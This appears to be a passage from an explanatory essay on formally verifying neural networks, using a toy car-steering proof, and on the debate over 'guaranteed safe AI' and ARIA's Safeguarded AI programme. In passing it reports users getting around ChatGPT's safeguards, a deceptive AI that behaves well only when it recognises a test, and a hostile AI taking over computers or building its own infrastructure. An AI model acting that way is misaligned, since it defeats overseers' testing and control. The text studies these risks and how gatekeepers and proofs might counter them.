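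Daggitt and colleagues describe the gap using three properties. Ψ is what the whole system must do, Φ is what the controller must do in meaningful units, and Ξ is what the bare network must do. Let f be the trained network, e the embedding, u the conversion of the network's output back into meaningful units, and s(h) the whole program when it uses the controller h. The proof then needs three lemmas:

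- for every controller h: Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))
- for every network g: Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
- Ξ(f)

Here u ∘ g ∘ e means "apply e, then g, then u". Interactive theorem provers suit the lemma about the whole program and specialised verifiers suit the lemma about the trained network, but neither suits the lemma in the middle. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, while using a theorem prover would require someone to write out Ξ by hand, perhaps for tens of thousands of inputs.

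For the car, Ξ is short. Let x₀ and x₁ be the current and previous readings after conversion, and y₀ the network's output. A counterexample has x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and satisfies one of these inequalities:

y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

This is the steering requirement after rescaling. A road engineer could judge whether "within 3.25 metres of the middle" is sensible, but would probably not notice if someone had typed 5.75 instead of 5.25.

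### One specification, three translations

Developers usually write the specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and nothing guarantees that the three versions agree. With Vehicle, they write Φ and the embedding once, in metres, and a compiler produces all three versions.

For training, the compiler produces a logical loss, using DL2 or one of four fuzzy logics. For verification, it rewrites the requirement in terms of the network's own inputs and outputs and sends the resulting queries to Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and cannot handle a specification that mixes "for all" with "there exists", so Vehicle rejects such specifications and gives the reason.

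For the theorem prover, Vehicle writes Agda code that states Φ as a fact about the network. The network is usually too large to represent in Agda, so Agda queries Vehicle instead of checking the fact itself. Vehicle stores the verifier's verdict with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations into losses and queries are correct and agree with each other. They have not proved this for the translation into Agda code.

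The loss function that Daggitt and colleagues printed for the car in 2024 shows why the verifier is still necessary. It multiplies how far the network's output falls below its lower limit by how far the sensor readings lie outside ±3.25. The second factor is zero when the readings are inside that range, so a network that outputs −5 when both readings are 0 gets a loss of 0, even though it breaks the lower limit by 3.75. DL2's rule for "if A then B" uses the loss of "not A", which would be positive here. This may be only a slip in the printed example, since there is a proof that the translation is correct. Either way, Marabou would reject such a network, because Marabou's queries come from the specification, not the loss.

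### What the car theorem assumes

The equations of motion explain the theorem's two limits, 1 per step for shifts in wind speed and 0.25 for the sensor error. At each step, the car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed, and the network's output is added to the velocity. Let pₜ be the position at step t, cₜ the network's output and dₜ the shift in wind speed. Then:

pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + cₜ + dₜ₊₁

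Let eₜ be the sensor error, so that the reading is pₜ + eₜ. Marabou has proved that the output cancels twice the current reading minus the previous one, except for a remainder rₜ smaller than 1.25. Substituting this removes the positions on the right-hand side:

pₜ₊₁ = rₜ − 2eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + dₜ₊₁

The largest possible distance from the middle is therefore just under 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3, which is half the width of the road. The next reading lies within ±3.25, so the network's property applies again and the argument repeats.

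The proof has no slack. The table shows what these equations allow when an assumption is false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step | With a shift of 1.5, the car can be up to 3.5 from the middle |
| The sensor error is at most 0.25 | With an error of 0.35, the car can be up to 3.3 from the middle |
| The car's sideways velocity has no limit | With a limit of 10 and a wind that strengthens by 1 per step, a car with perfect sensors and exact cancellation leaves the road at step 12 |
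| Steering takes effect by the next step | With one extra step of delay, a single shift of 1 sends the same car to 1, 2, 1, −3 and then −7 |
| The car starts in a suitable state | A car that starts in the middle in still air, but with a sideways velocity of 5, is off the road after one step |

The usual one-sentence statement of the theorem includes only the limits on wind and sensor error. The other assumptions are in the model. The least realistic is that speed has no limit, since a real car can't slide sideways as fast as the wind might require. Daggitt and colleagues say they let both speeds grow without limit for simplicity, and they call the example a toy.

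If Marabou could prove a stronger property of the network, that the remainder is always below 0.5, the theorem would tolerate wind shifts of up to 1.75. But in general, no property of the network can make up for a wrong model. Suppose the car is in the middle of the road and one faulty reading puts it at 3. The verified inequality then requires the network to steer so hard that the car ends up between 3.75 and 8.25 units away on the other side, and a network that did not respond to the reading would violate its specification.

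### Behaviour that nobody can specify

If a camera replaced the car's position sensor, the requirement would begin "for every picture in which the car is x metres from the middle", and nobody knows how to write that condition in terms of pixels. No formula defines the pictures that show a pedestrian, either. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle is not easy to apply to vision and language.

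Local robustness, the usual substitute, replaces "every picture of a pedestrian" with "every picture very close to this one, which a person has labelled". One common form, which Capucci and colleagues use as their example, only limits how much the output may change and doesn't involve the label, so a network that gives the same output for every picture satisfies it.

One way round the problem is to specify the whole system instead of the perception component. "The car never hits anything" is easier to formalise than "the detector recognises every pedestrian". But a proof about the whole car still needs an assumption about the detector, such as a maximum error, and that assumption has to come from measurement. If the proof assumed that a camera network's error never exceeded 0.25, but the error stayed within that limit in only 99.9% of frames, the assumption would fail about once every 100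 seconds at ten frames per second.

Some researchers think the obstacle is permanent. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone is weak support, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools now do it routinely for small ones. The difficulty with pedestrians comes before verification, because there is no statement to verify.

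### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless believe that proofs could make very capable AI systems safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They then joined Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* combined several such proposals into one framework. Their argument has roughly these premises:

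- Dangerous AI systems need a quantitative safety guarantee, which testing alone cannot provide.
- People can build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- People can write a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier can prove that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model.
- The system in use is the one that the proof describes.

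The car theorem has the same structure on a tiny scale. Its equations of motion are the world model, staying on the road is the specification, and Marabou and Agda together are the verifier. Most properties in the verification competition relate a network's inputs only to its outputs, so they need no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to verify outcomes in the world, which does require one.

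#### Whether testing is enough

OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues take this as a sign that testing can miss problems, and add that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

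Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees. He says no engineered system in the physical world comes with the kind of proof these researchers hope for. When engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the lander would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

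Part of this dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson takes the proponents to want a failure rate of zero, but their definition also accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time grows. These weaker guarantees are easier to achieve but closer to ordinary safety engineering. The bridge example supports the weaker kind, since theory made bridges safer without any formal proof that a particular bridge would stand.

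#### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson's main example is DNA. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting point. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

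Omohundro, one of the proponents, replied to Dickson's essay that physicists already know the basic laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits. This is true but doesn't solve the problem, because knowing the laws doesn't mean we can compute them for a human body. Other commenters disagreed about how well physicists can derive even the freezing of water from those laws.

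A better reply is that a world model can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, without predicting everything, and the verifier can then check that the system is safe for all of them. However, a larger set leaves fewer actions that are provably safe. For example, a car can hardly drive past a pedestrian if the model allows the pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment. The same problem arises for a chatbot, which can hardly answer a question if the model allows a reader to misuse any piece of information.

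Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's own error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten steps per second and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee falls to 96.5% after one hour.

An ε measured in ordinary use may also be far too low for a system that searches for the best plan, as with the planner whose simulator omitted a wall. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models whose error can be measured and corrected during use, but this is still largely a research plan.

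Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that it must be possible to build an accurate model, because an AI system can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for planning. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a defender's model must be right about every plan that the verifier might approve.

#### Whether anyone can define harm

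A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Dalrymple and colleagues raise both difficulties themselves, and also warn that a rough substitute for "harm" may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

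A commenter on Dickson's essay shows that the problem arises even for ordinary software. Programmers could in principle prove that a program always meets its specification. But to prove that it also never triggers an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, they would have to cover the code of every system it might contact, since each message it sends might look normal. Software is the easy case because its behaviour is exact and repeatable.

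The proponents' most convincing answer is to specify less. They suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Another comment says Dickson attacks a broader claim than this. That is only partly fair, because the proponents' paper also proposes a system that proves that the risk from any given DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against that broader proposal but has little force against a fixed list, though a fixed list doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on it.

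Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications that use logic for the overall structure and neural networks for concepts such as "pedestrian". Such specifications are easier to write, but they bring back the original problem. A verifier could prove that a car never hits anything the network labels a pedestrian, but the car might still hit a person the network failed to recognise.

#### Checking the output instead of the network

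Verifiers cannot yet handle very large networks, but the proponents have a good answer, which is to require proofs about the network's outputs instead of the network itself. A gatekeeper can check each output before it takes effect and let through only those that come with a valid proof. The system that produces the outputs can then be large, opaque and untrusted, because checking a proof is easy even if finding one is hard.

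For the simulated car, the output layer that keeps the steering within its permitted range could serve as the gatekeeper. The theorem would then hold no matter what system proposes the steering, even a language model. But a faulty sensor would still send the car off the road, because the gatekeeper relies on the same world model.

Translating a program from one language to another suits this method well. A language model can write the new version, and a verifier can check that it behaves like the old one. The old program serves as most of the specification. A faithful translation would copy any mistakes in the old program, so Dalrymple and colleagues also require the new code to be free of certain security flaws.

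Some outputs have to take effect before a proof is ready, and refusing them can also be dangerous. For example, a car cannot switch off its controller on a motorway. The framework therefore includes a verified backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state.

A related idea is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary, verifiable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of this approach with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that captures how they recognise their mother. Rewriting may therefore be most difficult for the skills that are hardest to specify.

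Hatfield-Dodds objects that using only verified tools in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers would bear the main cost only once, because they could reuse the same specifications and verification methods for each new system. That seems plausible for narrow tasks such as translating code, but less so for a general assistant, whose users constantly ask for things that no existing specification covers.

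#### Which machine the proof describes

Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make smallpox. The buyer can check the proof but, as Dickson points out, cannot easily check that their machine has the same circuits as the one described in the proof. The user of a chatbot on a remote server cannot inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

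Tegmark and Omohundro propose building up from simple hardware that provably meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Vehicle's fingerprint does a small part of this by tying a proof to one network file, but not to the car that is supposed to use it. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), which sets out the aims of a British research programme, still lists this problem as open.

### What AI-written proofs change

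In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. The forecast has held up, and AI systems now write long proofs that a theorem prover such as Lean can check. This matters because labour has been the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software. Few people can do it, and the effort grows quickly with the size of the program.

It also weakens one of Dickson's predictions, that AI would greatly help formal verification only once it far surpassed people, if at all. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, and expected the main difficulties to be in modelling and specification. For example, even if it were easier to prove that the car stays on the road, the proof would still assume that the car can slide sideways at any speed.

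AI-written proofs also make mistakes in the specification more dangerous, because fewer people will work through the details. Suppose someone swaps two signs and writes that the steering requirement applies when the reading is at least 3.25 and at most −3.25. No number meets that condition, so the statement is true of every network. An AI system could prove it at once, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

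AI can help to find such errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking it to criticise a specification or to produce cases in which two versions disagree. In this example, asking for a single reading to which the requirement applies would reveal the mistake. However, the problem can easily return. In their plan for translating mathematics automatically, a formal statement counts as a correct translation if an AI system can prove it and it is useful in the same way as the original, but a wrong translation could pass both tests.

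Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. Ammann directs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's recent history shows how the proponents have responded to faster progress in AI.

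The original plan included training specialised AI systems to write world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled this training because general AI models would probably soon acquire the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. It later made cybersecurity its initial focus and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects are continuing. Eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

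The programme has also lowered its political ambitions. It began in 2024 with the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, for example by securing the software that AI-assisted attackers might target.

ARIA's stated reason is the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of writing specifications. Still, specifications are easiest to find in cybersecurity. Programmers can state exactly what it means for a program never to read outside its own memory. An earlier American programme showed that proofs of such properties can matter in practice. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

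Secure software would make it harder for a hostile AI system to take over computers, and Omohundro considers protecting infrastructure this way the main goal. A commenter answered that such a system might build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves.
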